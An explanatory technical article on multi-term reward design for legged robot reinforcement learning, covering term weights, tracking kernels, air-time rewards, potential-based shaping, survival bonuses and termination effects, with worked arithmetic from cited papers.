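# Multi-Term Reward Engineering for Robot Locomotion and Manipulation

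## What is a multi-term reward, and why do robots need one?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Robotics researchers use it to teach legged robots to walk and robot hands to grasp, usually in simulation. They call the score the reward and the controller the policy, which in practice is a neural network. To compute a robot's reward, engineers usually take many measured quantities, such as speed error, joint torque and the jerkiness of the commands, multiply each by a number that sets how much it counts, and add the results.

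### From observation to torque

A walking policy runs in a loop, dozens of times a second. Each pass starts from an observation, a list of numbers that describes the robot's state and the commands it has received. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the observation for the Unitree G1 humanoid has 310 entries: how fast the body moves and turns, which way gravity points relative to it, the commanded velocity, the position and velocity of 37 joints, the previous action, and 187 measurements of the ground around the robot. The network uses these to compute an action with one number per joint, which makes 37 numbers for the G1 and 12 for the four-legged ANYmal.

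Those numbers are target positions for the joints, usually offsets from a default standing pose. A simple proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns each target into motor torque. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) gives the usual formula:

τ = Kp (q₀ + a − q) − Kd q̇

Here q₀ is the joint's default angle, a is the action, q is the current angle and q̇ is the joint's velocity. The Kp part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the Kd part acts like a damper. The PD controller runs much faster than the policy network. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (Siekmann, Godse and colleagues, 2020), the policy trained for the two-legged robot Cassie issued targets 40 times a second, while the PD controllers ran 2,000 times a second.

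The stiffness of that spring affects learning as well as control. Early in training, the policy explores by adding random noise to its targets. In a light robot, the noise produces a stutter that soon turns into quick little steps, and the robot learns to stand. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for large humanoids. If a robot doubles in every dimension, the stiffness it needs to hold itself up grows about sixteenfold, while its motors' torque grows only eightfold. Random targets then push the motors to their limits, and the robot learns slowly.

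### The training run

After every step the simulator computes a reward. Training maximises the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes each later reward count a little less. At γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 0.61 of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for about 0.08. A walking policy trained this way therefore gives little weight to anything more than a few seconds ahead, which seems to do little harm when the task is to follow a commanded speed. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on that task with 0.97 than with 0.99, but keeps 0.99 for the harder task of copying whole-body human motion.

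The modern form of the training run goes back to *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), which simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics card. An episode lasted at most 20 seconds and ended early if the robot's body hit the ground. Every copy took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, before the algorithm updated the network using all 98,304 samples. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. It then makes actions more probable if they turn out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if they turn out worse. After 1,500 updates the policy could climb stairs. The training took under 20 minutes and works out to about 34 days of robot time. Four years later, Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid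 on rough ground in 15 minutes, also on one card, with algorithms that reuse old data instead of discarding it after each update.

### Moving to the real machine

To deploy the policy, Rudin and colleagues stopped training it, fed it readings from the robot's own sensors and sent its outputs directly to the motors as joint targets. Simulated friction, mass and motor behaviour never exactly match the real robot's, and the resulting difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on hardware is called the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the uncertain quantities during training so that the policy learns to work across a range they hope includes the real values. Rudin and colleagues drew each robot's friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25, added sensor noise, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Siekmann and colleagues varied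 joint damping from 0.3 to 4 times its default value and joint mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times.

A policy trained on a wide range of floors, from ice to rubber, tends to move cautiously on all of them. Morgenstein and colleagues write that the strategy has fallen out of practice and that teams now prefer to measure the robot more exactly. This looks too strong as a description of the whole field. Only six months earlier, Seo and colleagues had randomised friction, body mass, centre of mass and motor gains for their motion-copying policies, and they reported steadier behaviour on the real robot as a result. Either way, engineers train a policy, deploy it, find the mismatch, correct the simulator and train again. Fast training matters mostly because they repeat this cycle so often.

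### The weighted sum

At each step the reward has the form

r = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

where each rᵢ is a reward term, one measured quantity, and wᵢ is its weight. The sums vary a good deal in length. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, Seo and colleagues fewer than ten, and *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23. Seo and colleagues describe twenty or more as traditional for humanoids, and blame that length for brittle training and slow tuning.

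*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) sorts its 14 reward terms for ANYmal and 16 for the GR-1 humanoid into three groups. Most rewards for legged robots fit the same scheme. Task terms reward doing the job, such as following a commanded speed. Regularisation terms penalise undesirable ways of doing it, such as using high torque or changing joint commands abruptly. Style terms favour a particular posture or gait, such as a straight body or longer steps.

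The size of a weight can mislead a newcomer who doesn't know the typical size of the quantity it multiplies. In He and colleagues' reward for ANYmal, tracking the commanded linear velocity has a weight of 5, and joint acceleration has a weight of 0.00000025. The second weight is tiny because squared accelerations are huge. If all 12 joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, the squares add up to 120,000 and the penalty is 0.03, while velocity tracking contributes at most 5.

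Researchers also disagree on the labels. *Attention-Based Map Encoding* classifies foot slippage as style, while *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) classifies everything except velocity tracking as style, including torque penalties. The labels normally don't affect training, because the algorithm receives only the total reward. A policy that loses 0.1 on speed and gains 0.1 on torque gets the same total, even if the designer considered one more important than the other. Nearly every difficulty with these rewards starts from how the terms trade off against each other.

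### Dense and sparse rewards

A robot rewarded only for success, instead of by a sum of terms, may never start learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a flag ten metres away and 0 otherwise, which is called a sparse reward. An untrained walker falls over almost at once, so thousands of simulated copies all score zero, and the algorithm has no better attempt to learn from. A dense reward gives graded feedback at every step. If the reward rises as the robot's speed approaches the commanded speed, a robot that stumbles forward scores slightly higher than one that topples backward, and the algorithm can learn from the difference.

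Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) explain in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that sparse or delayed rewards make estimates of a policy's performance noisy and the learning signal weak. Engineers therefore add denser reward terms that they expect to increase with success.

The distinction between sparse and steady terms depends on when a term carries information, not how often the simulator computes it. A penalty for exceeding a joint limit may be computed at every step and still be zero nearly always. *TactileStep* (2026), a humanoid walking method that uses touch sensors in the soles, treats such terms as sparse and uses a separate critic for them, so that rare events do not disturb the value estimates for the steady terms.

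### Why "move forward" is too little

Speed is a dense signal, but a single speed term leaves almost all of the robot's motion unspecified. A walking command usually consists of three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. To produce them, the policy sets 12 to 37 joint targets at every control step. The robot can satisfy the command by hopping, dragging a leg or taking ten quick, stiff-legged steps a second. Many of these motions would overheat a real motor or strip a gearbox, but a simulator that models neither effect won't prevent them.

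Siekmann and colleagues found in 2020 that rewards such as "move forward" led to widely varying behaviour, and that the resulting policies were often inefficient, infeasible or unsafe on a real robot. Adding terms reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. With a sum of nine reward terms, Rudin and colleagues always got ANYmal to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low until they tuned the weights. When they used the same setup on Cassie, they had to add a reward for standing on a single foot before the robot would walk.

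Even a very detailed task term may need other reward terms alongside it. *Athena-WBC* (2026) trains a humanoid controller to follow recorded motion clips, so its task term specifies far more than a speed. Removing the smoothness penalties from the reward raised high-frequency energy in the commands, roughly the amount of shaking, above that of a baseline policy on 4,309 of 4,319 clips. Tracking accuracy improved somewhat without the penalties, but tracking alone did not produce a controller fit for hardware.

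Some terms exist because the controller must work on a real robot. Siekmann and colleagues penalised violent pelvis motion partly because it adds noise to the state estimator, the software that works out the robot's orientation and velocity from its sensors. The term would be much less useful in a simulation where the controller knows the state exactly.

### An added term usually moves the goal

So the designer adds terms. The central difficulty is that the policy that maximises their sum can differ from the one that maximises the original objective. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that is meant to walk fast. Adding a term for human-like gait helps the robot learn to walk, but may then stop it from discovering a faster gait that doesn't look human.

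The effect can be much worse than a loss of speed. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) work through a toy problem in which an agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives +2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. With no discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

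Potential-based terms avoid the problem. Each one uses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state of the robot and its surroundings. When the state changes from s to s′, the term adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which is the gain in potential after discounting.

In the toy problem, this means adding a reward of −3 for each backward move as well as +3 for each forward one. A round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus. In general, the added terms cancel along any path and leave only the potential of the starting state (*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, 2025), which the policy cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such terms leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added term may make a worse policy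 optimal.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues noted in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most terms in robot rewards are not potential-based, before testing terms that are on a humanoid. This is partly habit, but probably more because designers often want a term to change which behavior is optimal. A torque penalty, for example, is meant to make a gentle walk score higher than a violent one at the same speed. A potential-based term could not do this, because it leaves the optimal behavior unchanged.

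The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and training runs stop well short of that. Lee and colleagues found that methods with the guarantee often did worse than simply training on the ordinary dense terms. In practice, how a term guides the search can matter more than whether it preserves the optimum, and a single term can affect both. A reward for an upright torso teaches a falling robot which way is up in the first minutes of training, but by the end it discourages the robot from leaning forward, which might let it run faster.

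## Which terms make up a reward for walking, and what does each do?

Most rewards for four-legged robots still resemble the nine-term sum that Rudin and colleagues published for ANYmal in 2021. Two of its terms define the task, six penalise side effects, and one rewards longer steps. The weights in their paper differ from those in legged_gym, the code they released. Context7's *Isaac Gym Environments for Legged Robots*, an automatically generated summary of that code, includes a sample configuration. ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab, which maintains legged_gym, has since moved its environments to Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer simulation framework. *Bridging the Gap* gives ANYmal's weights in Isaac Lab as of 2026.

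| Term | Quantity | Paper, 2021 | Released code | Isaac Lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | exp(−‖v\*xy − vxy‖²/0.25) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | exp(−(ω\*z − ωz)²/0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | vz² | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | ‖ωxy‖² | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | ‖q̈‖² + ‖q̇‖² | −0.001 | 0 (velocity part) | −0.00000025 (acceleration only) |
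| Joint torque | ‖τ‖² | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.00001 |
| Action rate | squared change in joint targets | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Collisions | number of collisions | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Feet air time | sum over feet of (air time − 0.5 s) | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |

An asterisk marks a commanded value. The x and y axes are horizontal and z is vertical, so ωz is the turning rate and ωxy contains the roll and pitch rates.

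Rudin and colleagues multiply every weight by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds. There are fifty steps in a second, so each weight gives the reward per second of steady motion. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to a later fork of the code called LeggedGym-Ex, recommends reading weights this way because their meaning then doesn't depend on the control rate. All amounts below are per second unless noted.

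### Following the command

Both tracking terms pass the error through a tracking kernel, exp(−error²/0.25), which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. If the command is 1.0 m/s, a robot walking at 0.8 m/s has a squared error of 0.04 and earns exp(−0.04/0.25) = 0.85. At 0.5 m/s it earns 0.37, and standing still it earns 0.02.

The turning term makes standing still much more rewarding. If the command includes no turn, a motionless robot matches the commanded turning rate exactly and collects the full 0.5, which with the 0.02 it earns for speed makes 0.52. A robot early in training that stumbles forward at 0.3 m/s while its body turns at 0.5 rad/s earns 0.14 for speed and 0.18 for turning, a total of 0.32 before penalties. The reward therefore dips between standing and walking, and a policy that never explores past the dip will learn to stand still.

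LeggedGym-Ex advises against penalising the error directly, because the error has no upper limit, whereas the kernel stays between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a simulated robot that tumbles at high speed would receive an enormous penalty, and a few such falls could outweigh the ordinary steps in a training batch.

### The width of the tracking kernel

The kernel is nearly flat far from the target, so the algorithm can learn little from large errors. The number that divides the error, usually written σ, determines how large the error must be before the kernel flattens. The speed reward for a command of 1.0 m/s is as follows.

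| Actual speed | σ = 1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.37 | 0.018 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.44 | 0.039 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 m/s | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With σ = 0.25, a robot that speeds up from 0 to 0.1 m/s gains only 0.02, but averaging over thousands of simulated robots can reveal the difference. With σ = 0.0625, the same improvement adds about 0.000002, so exploration noise hides it and the term behaves like a sparse reward. With a wide kernel, σ = 1, a robot at 0.8 m/s already gets 96% of the reward, and even a small torque penalty can outweigh what it would gain by speeding up further. The reward changes fastest at an error of √(σ/2), which is 0.35 m/s for σ = 0.25.

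The strongest reason to use a narrow kernel is that a wide one rewards standing still when the commanded speed is low. If the command is 0.3 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 0.70 of the speed reward at σ = 0.25, but only 0.37 at σ = 0.09. *AURA* (2025), in which language-model agents write the training files, includes a reward with σ = 0.09 for speed and 0.1 for turning. According to comments in the file, the narrow values enforce true stepping and prevent shuffling. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but the comments show only what the values were intended to do.

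The kernel's width depends on the formula as well as on σ, so it helps to check both before copying a value. *Bridging the Gap* divides the squared error by σ² with σ = 0.5, which gives the same kernel as Rudin and colleagues. *Robotic World Model* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) also divide by σ², but with σ = 0.25, so their kernels are four times narrower in squared error. With the formulas as written, a robot at 0.8 m/s would earn 0.53 in those two papers and 0.85 in *Bridging the Gap*. The three papers share authors and most of their formulas, so the difference may be only a notation error. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the original width, with σ = 0.25, to teach the four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk on two legs.

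### Keeping the body steady

Two terms penalise uncommanded body motion. With the paper's weight of 4, bobbing up and down at 0.2 m/s reduces the reward by 0.16. Rolling or pitching at 1 rad/s reduces it by 0.05.

On stairs, the penalty on vertical speed conflicts with the task. Rudin and colleagues used one set of rewards for every terrain, including stairs with steps 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep. A robot that obeys a forward command of 0.75 m/s on those stairs also rises at 0.5 m/s. The vertical penalty is then 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, which cancels the entire speed reward. Counting only these two terms, the forward speed that maximizes reward on the stairs is a little under 0.5 m/s, or about 0.6 m/s with the released code's weight of 2. This calculation uses vertical speed along gravity, as the paper does. The penalty would be smaller if the simulator measured vertical speed along the robot's own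 tilted axis.

### Protecting the joints and motors

The torque term penalises the sum of the squared joint torques. For twelve joints at 20 Nm each, that sum is 4,800, so a weight of 0.00002 gives a penalty of about 0.1. Because each torque is squared, one joint at 40 Nm adds as much penalty as four joints at 20 Nm, so the term favours spreading the load over several joints.

The joint-motion term discourages fast, abrupt leg movement, and the action-rate term discourages jitter from sharp changes in the joint targets between control steps. The action-rate weights, 0.25 in the paper and 0.01 in the code, are hard to compare because Rudin and colleagues use the change in action per second, while LeggedGym-Ex and Isaac Lab use the difference between consecutive actions. At 50 steps a second, the squared rate is 2,500 times the squared difference.

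Rudin and colleagues count a collision when a knee or shank touches anything, or when a foot hits a vertical surface. Contact with the base ends the episode instead. The paper and the released code differ most on the weight of this term. A robot that scraped one shank along the ground for the whole episode would lose a thousandth of its speed reward at the paper's weight of 0.001, and all of it at the code's weight of 1.

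### The air-time term

The air-time term is meant to prevent a robot from following a speed command with tiny, rapid steps. In LeggedGym-Ex's code, a timer for each foot runs while the foot is off the ground. When the foot lands, the term adds the foot's air time minus a threshold, and the timer resets to zero. Between landings the term is zero. It is also zero when the commanded speed is below 0.2 m/s, so that a robot told to stand gains nothing by marching on the spot.

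The reward for a swing is given at touchdown because the swing's length is known only once it ends, and a reward that grew throughout the swing would favour a robot that held one foot up indefinitely.

The threshold is what penalises short steps. Rudin and colleagues set it at 0.5 seconds, so a swing of 0.3 seconds scores −0.2 and a swing of 0.1 seconds scores −0.4. Shorter steps also land more often, which multiplies the loss. Each landing counts at 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If each of four feet spends half its time in the air, the term adds

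0.08 × (1 − 0.5/T)

per second, where T is the length of a swing in seconds. Shuffling with swings of 0.1 seconds costs 0.32. Swings of 0.3 seconds cost 0.05, and even very slow steps of 1 second earn only 0.04. In effect the term is a steep penalty on shuffling that becomes a faint bonus for long strides. LeggedGym-Ex uses a threshold of 0.3 seconds, which turns a 0.4-second swing from a loss into a gain.

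*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) gives a reward throughout the swing, equal to the smallest of the foot's current time in the air, the duration of the previous swing, and 0.75 seconds. The reward grows as the swing goes on, so the total for one step rises with the square of the air time. A 0.4-second swing earns four times as much as a 0.2-second swing.

That squaring would favour a limp if the formula left out the previous swing. Alternating swings of 0.2 and 0.6 seconds would earn 0.20 in total, against 0.16 for two even swings of 0.4 seconds. With the previous swing as a limit, the limp earns only 0.12. The robot still collects reward for as long as a foot stays up, so the speed terms have to make it put the foot down.

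Weights for the air-time term vary widely. Isaac Lab uses 0.125 for ANYmal, 0.01 for Unitree's small quadrupeds and 0.25 for humanoids, which have a separate two-legged version of the term. *Robotic World Model* uses 0.5 for ANYmal and turns the term off for the G1 humanoid. The robot maker Menlo uses 0.5 to discourage shuffling in Asimov, its pair of humanoid legs.

### The gaits that came out

None of the nine terms specifies a gait, yet ANYmal trotted in every run, moving diagonal pairs of legs together. The penalties on vertical, roll and pitch motion probably favour a trot because it keeps the body fairly level. The formulas also seem to help explain the dragging legs and odd body heights.

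The reward has no term for body height, so a crouching robot and a tall one can earn the same tracking reward, and their total rewards differ mostly because the two postures need different amounts of torque. The air-time term applies only when a foot lands, so it penalizes normal 0.3-second steps but not a foot that stays on the ground. The paper's collision weight is so small that scraping a shank along the floor adds almost no penalty. Rudin and colleagues did not test these explanations, and other causes are possible.

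The same reward worked without changes on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, the team changed the motor gains, the default pose and the torque penalty, and it also walked well.

The formulas also suggest why Cassie needed its extra single-foot reward. A biped must balance on one leg for part of every stride, and early in training it can do so only for an instant. The air-time term penalizes these brief attempts. The single-foot term rewards them, which is probably why it helped.

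### Why raw weights mislead

The weight on the joint-motion term can be badly misleading without its units. Joint accelerations of 100 rad/s² incur a penalty of only 0.03 under He and colleagues' weight, but would incur 120 under Rudin and colleagues' printed weight of 0.001, when perfect tracking earns 1.5 in all. No robot could learn to walk with that penalty, so the team cannot have applied the printed weight to accelerations. It would suit joint velocities, where 12 joints moving at 3 rad/s would incur a penalty of 0.11. Isaac Lab's weight for acceleration is 4,000 times smaller than the printed one.

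The torque weight also depends on the robot's size. Isaac Lab's weight for the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2 is 20 times its weight for ANYmal. Small robots use smaller torques, and with these weights 4.5 Nm in each joint of a Go1 is penalized as much as 20 Nm in each joint of an ANYmal. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalty for the A1 in 2021.

Menlo's reward puts a weight of −1.25 on the ratio of horizontal to vertical force at the foot and −0.0005 on contact force above about 350 newtons. If the force penalty is linear, a landing 200 newtons over that threshold reduces the reward by 0.1, the same as a force ratio of 0.08.

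These differences become a problem when one training run covers several robots. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one controller for a group of quadrupeds that share the velocity-tracking goal but have different penalty weights. Robots with large rewards or penalties would dominate the learning, so the method tracks the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each robot's returns and divides that robot's rewards by the spread when it exceeds 1.

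For a single robot, the remedy is simpler. LeggedGym-Ex logs each term after weighting, summed over the episode, so engineers can directly compare how much each term contributes.

### Adding the terms or multiplying them

In a weighted sum, penalties can outweigh the task reward. Suppose a half-trained robot earns 0.3 per step for tracking and loses 0.5 in penalties, for a total of −0.2. It can then raise its return by ignoring the command, or by falling over early to end the episode.

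Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, use a product to prevent this:

r = r_task × exp(c_aux × r_aux)

Here r_task is the sum of the positive tracking terms, r_aux is the sum of the negative penalty terms, and c_aux is a positive constant. The exponential always lies between 0 and 1, so penalties can shrink the task reward but never push the total below zero. If the exponent is −0.5, the half-trained robot's total reward is 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18. Better tracking always raises the total, and does so more when the motion is smooth.

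Margolis and Agrawal give c_aux as 0.02, which looks like a misprint. With their torque weight of 0.00002, 12 joints each applying 10 Nm give r_aux = −0.024. Multiplying r_aux by 0.02 would cut the task reward by 0.05%, too little to affect the motion, while dividing it by 0.02 would cut the reward by 70%, which seems closer to the intended effect of a penalty.

The product has drawbacks too. In a sum, a given saving in torque adds the same reward at any speed, but in a product the amount depends on the task reward, so a robot stuck against a wall gains almost nothing from moving gently. The product also doesn't remove the dip in reward between standing and stumbling, because both tracking terms that create it are inside r_task.

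Other designs lie between the two. LeggedGym-Ex adds the terms and, by default, replaces any negative total with zero. This also removes the gain from ending an episode early, but it gives bad and worse motions the same reward when both totals are negative. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* multiplies its tracking terms by an indicator that the robot is upright, and adds the penalties separately. A Go2 learning to walk on two legs therefore gets no tracking reward for following a command on all fours.

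### Twenty terms or nine

Rewards for humanoids have more terms partly because humanoids have more joints to control. In Isaac Lab, ANYmal has nine weights, the H1 humanoid has 13 and the G1 has 18. The G1's 18 weights use only 12 different formulas, though, because the knees, hips and ankles each have their own torque weight, and the hips, arms, fingers and torso each have their own penalty for straying from the default pose.

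A walking reward needs more terms when the robot has other tasks. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design*, train a humanoid that also aims its arms and two movable cameras. Their reward covers about 14 quantities, including gaze, swing timing, foot clearance, impact, self-collision and energy.

Seo and colleagues added a term only when they found it necessary. They kept these:

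- linear and angular velocity tracking
- a term that guides the height of the swinging foot
- a penalty for leaving the default pose
- penalties that keep the feet parallel and stop them crossing
- an alive bonus, a constant reward for each step without a fall
- penalties that keep the torso upright
- an action-rate penalty

This reward has roughly nine terms, about as many as Rudin and colleagues used for ANYmal, but the terms differ. It has none for torque, joint acceleration, collisions or air time. The foot-height term serves much of the same purpose as the air-time term, and other parts of the training set-up replace some of the other missing terms.

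Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground, which makes a collision penalty largely unnecessary. They also use symmetry augmentation, in which the algorithm learns from each experience and its left-right mirror image. This encourages an even gait without a reward term for it, and they found that it speeds up learning. The penalties start small and grow as the robots survive longer.

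Their domain randomisation is also heavy. Besides the usual friction, mass and motor gains, it varies the delay before an action takes effect, and the simulator pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest setting. The robot gets a new command every 10 seconds, and one in five is to stand still. Without these, it might walk on the spot when told to stand.

Seo and colleagues deployed the resulting policies on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with nearly the same reward for both. This is good evidence that a short reward can be enough for a usable walk, but weaker evidence about the terms they removed. Their comparisons vary the learning algorithm's settings and keep the reward fixed. Their learning curves for walking show only the tracking reward, which would hardly change if a policy used more energy or wore out its gears faster.

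*Bridging the Gap* also objects that the recipe depends on task-specific reward engineering, and tests its own method on seven robots with Isaac Lab's existing rewards. The objection is partly fair, since a penalty for crossing the feet makes sense only for certain bodies. But Isaac Lab's 18 weights for the G1 are at least as specific to one robot, and someone had to tune them too.

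## How do survival bonuses and early termination change what a robot learns?

Seo and colleagues give their humanoids an alive bonus and end the episode when the robot falls. The two work together because a robot that falls collects no more rewards, including the bonus. Ending the episode discourages falling if the lost rewards would have been positive, but encourages it if they would have been negative.

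### Falling as an escape

A half-trained robot whose penalties outweigh its tracking reward can gain by falling early, and the discount factor determines how much. Suppose its net reward is −0.28 per control step. If it stays on its feet indefinitely and never improves, its return at a discount factor of 0.99 is

−0.28 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.28 / (1 − 0.99) = −28

If the robot falls immediately, its return is 0, or −0.28 counting the step on which it falls. Among thousands of simulated copies, those that happen to fall early therefore get higher returns than the critic predicted. PPO makes the actions that led to those falls more probable, so the robot learns to fall.

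A skilled walker might earn +1 per step under the same reward, so falling is far from optimal. The robot still learns to fall because the critic predicts the return of the current, clumsy policy, and the training data contain no examples of the skilled walking that would make up for the early penalties.

### Bonuses, fall penalties and clipping

An alive bonus fixes this by adding reward for every step the robot stays upright. With a bonus of 0.5, the net reward is 0.22 per step, so staying up is worth +22, while falling is still worth 0. The break-even bonus is 0.28.

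Engineers can also add a one-time termination penalty when the robot falls. Staying up has a return of −28, so the penalty must exceed 28 to make falling worse. In general, it must exceed the net loss per step divided by 1 − γ.

The two remedies are nearly the same thing. If an episode ends after T steps, a bonus of b per step adds up to

b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ b/(1 − γ)

An alive bonus of b per step is equivalent to a constant that no behaviour can change plus a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at the moment of the fall. The penalty is discounted like any other reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.28 per step therefore has the same effect on the best policy as a fall penalty of about 28. The bonus only penalises falling, so it never changes the ranking of two policies that don't fall.

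A survival bonus and a termination penalty can still differ in how easily a robot learns from them. The robot receives the bonus at every step, but the penalty is a single large value at termination. An untrained robot falls in nearly every episode, so at first the penalty mostly rewards delaying the fall. Discounting reduces a penalty of 28 to 17 if the fall comes 50 steps later.

Clipping negative reward totals to zero, as LeggedGym-Ex does, removes a half-trained robot's incentive to fall, but until some of its steps have a positive total, it has no incentive to stay up either. Clipping also favours uneven motion. Two steps worth 0.1 each add up to 0.2, while a step worth 0.6 followed by a violent one worth −0.5 adds up to 0.1 without clipping and 0.6 with it. The robot can therefore gain by packing its roughest movements into a few steps. Engineers who also use a termination penalty must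 add it after clipping, or the clip erases it.

### When standing still is good enough

A large alive bonus makes a robot reluctant to take risks. Suppose walking earns w more per step than standing, but the learner has a probability p of falling at each step of walking. Standing is worth b/(1 − γ), and walking is worth (b + w)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Walking is the better choice only if

w > b × γp/(1 − γ)

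At a discount factor of 0.99, if a robot falls once every 100 steps on average while walking, the extra reward per step for walking over standing must exceed 0.99 times the survival bonus for walking to be the better choice. Once the robot falls only once every 1,000 steps, that threshold drops to about a tenth of the bonus. The bonus therefore discourages walking most early in training, when the robot falls often and most needs practice.

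Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. They trained it ten times with each bonus and scored every policy without the bonus for a fair comparison. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus the figure fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. These results fit the arithmetic well, though the test covers only three values, one simple body and one learning algorithm, TD3.

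They also found that a policy that outputs joint targets, as most walking policies do, gets stuck standing more easily than one that outputs torques, because it can stand by repeating one fixed set of targets. Reda and colleagues got Walker2D moving by starting episodes from a wide range of joint angles, then narrowing the range once it had a basic gait.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, went further and removed the survival bonus during training. Their method adds random changes to the weights of a linear policy, runs whole episodes, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. With the standard bonuses, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. After they removed the bonus, evaluation scores, which still included it, averaged above 11,500 on a simulated humanoid, the highest reported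 at the time.

This seems to contradict the result on Walker2D, where training without a bonus failed. The most likely explanation is that the algorithms explore differently. TD3 adds noise to every action, so its robots often fall while they learn, and a bonus helps them learn to balance. Mania and colleagues trained policies that act without noise, and some of these balance almost immediately. Mania and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's designers had added the bonuses to help noisy policies. If so, the right bonus depends on the learning algorithm as well as the robot.

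A survival bonus that makes up half of the available reward doesn't always stop a robot from learning to move. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*, Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025) trained a one-legged hopper with a bonus of 1 per step and a speed term that peaks at 1 when the hopper moves at 1 m/s. Standing still would earn about half the maximum. With ten decisions a second and full observations, their policies averaged 91% to 95% of the maximum, so they must have been hopping forward. They may have learned to hop because the speed term rises in proportion to speed, so going from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds 0.1, about five times what the usual tracking kernel adds.

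### What the benchmarks count as healthy

Much of the research on these bonuses uses Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated control tasks, or its maintained successor, Gymnasium. Gymnasium gives the bonus while the robot is "healthy" and ends the episode when it is not. These are the default values in version 5 of the tasks.

| Task | Bonus per step | Healthy means |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | torso above 0.7 m and tilted by less than 0.2 rad |
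| Walker2d | 1 | torso between 0.8 and 2.0 m high and tilted by less than 1 rad |
| Ant | 1 | torso between 0.2 and 1.0 m high |
| Humanoid | 5 | torso between 1.0 and 2.0 m high |

Hopper and Ant episodes also end if the simulated state takes on extreme values. Before version 5, the tasks gave the survival bonus even on the step when the robot fell.

These limits also restrict the robot's posture. A Hopper that leans forward by 12 degrees counts as fallen, and so does a Humanoid that kneels. Asai and colleagues set wider limits for their hopper, allowing 15 degrees of tilt one way and 30 degrees the other.

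The Humanoid's survival bonus is much larger than its other rewards. The speed term gives 1.25 per step at 1 m/s, so a humanoid that stands still earns about 80% as much as one walking at that speed. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 500 for falling, while walking at 1 m/s indefinitely would earn only 125 from the speed term.

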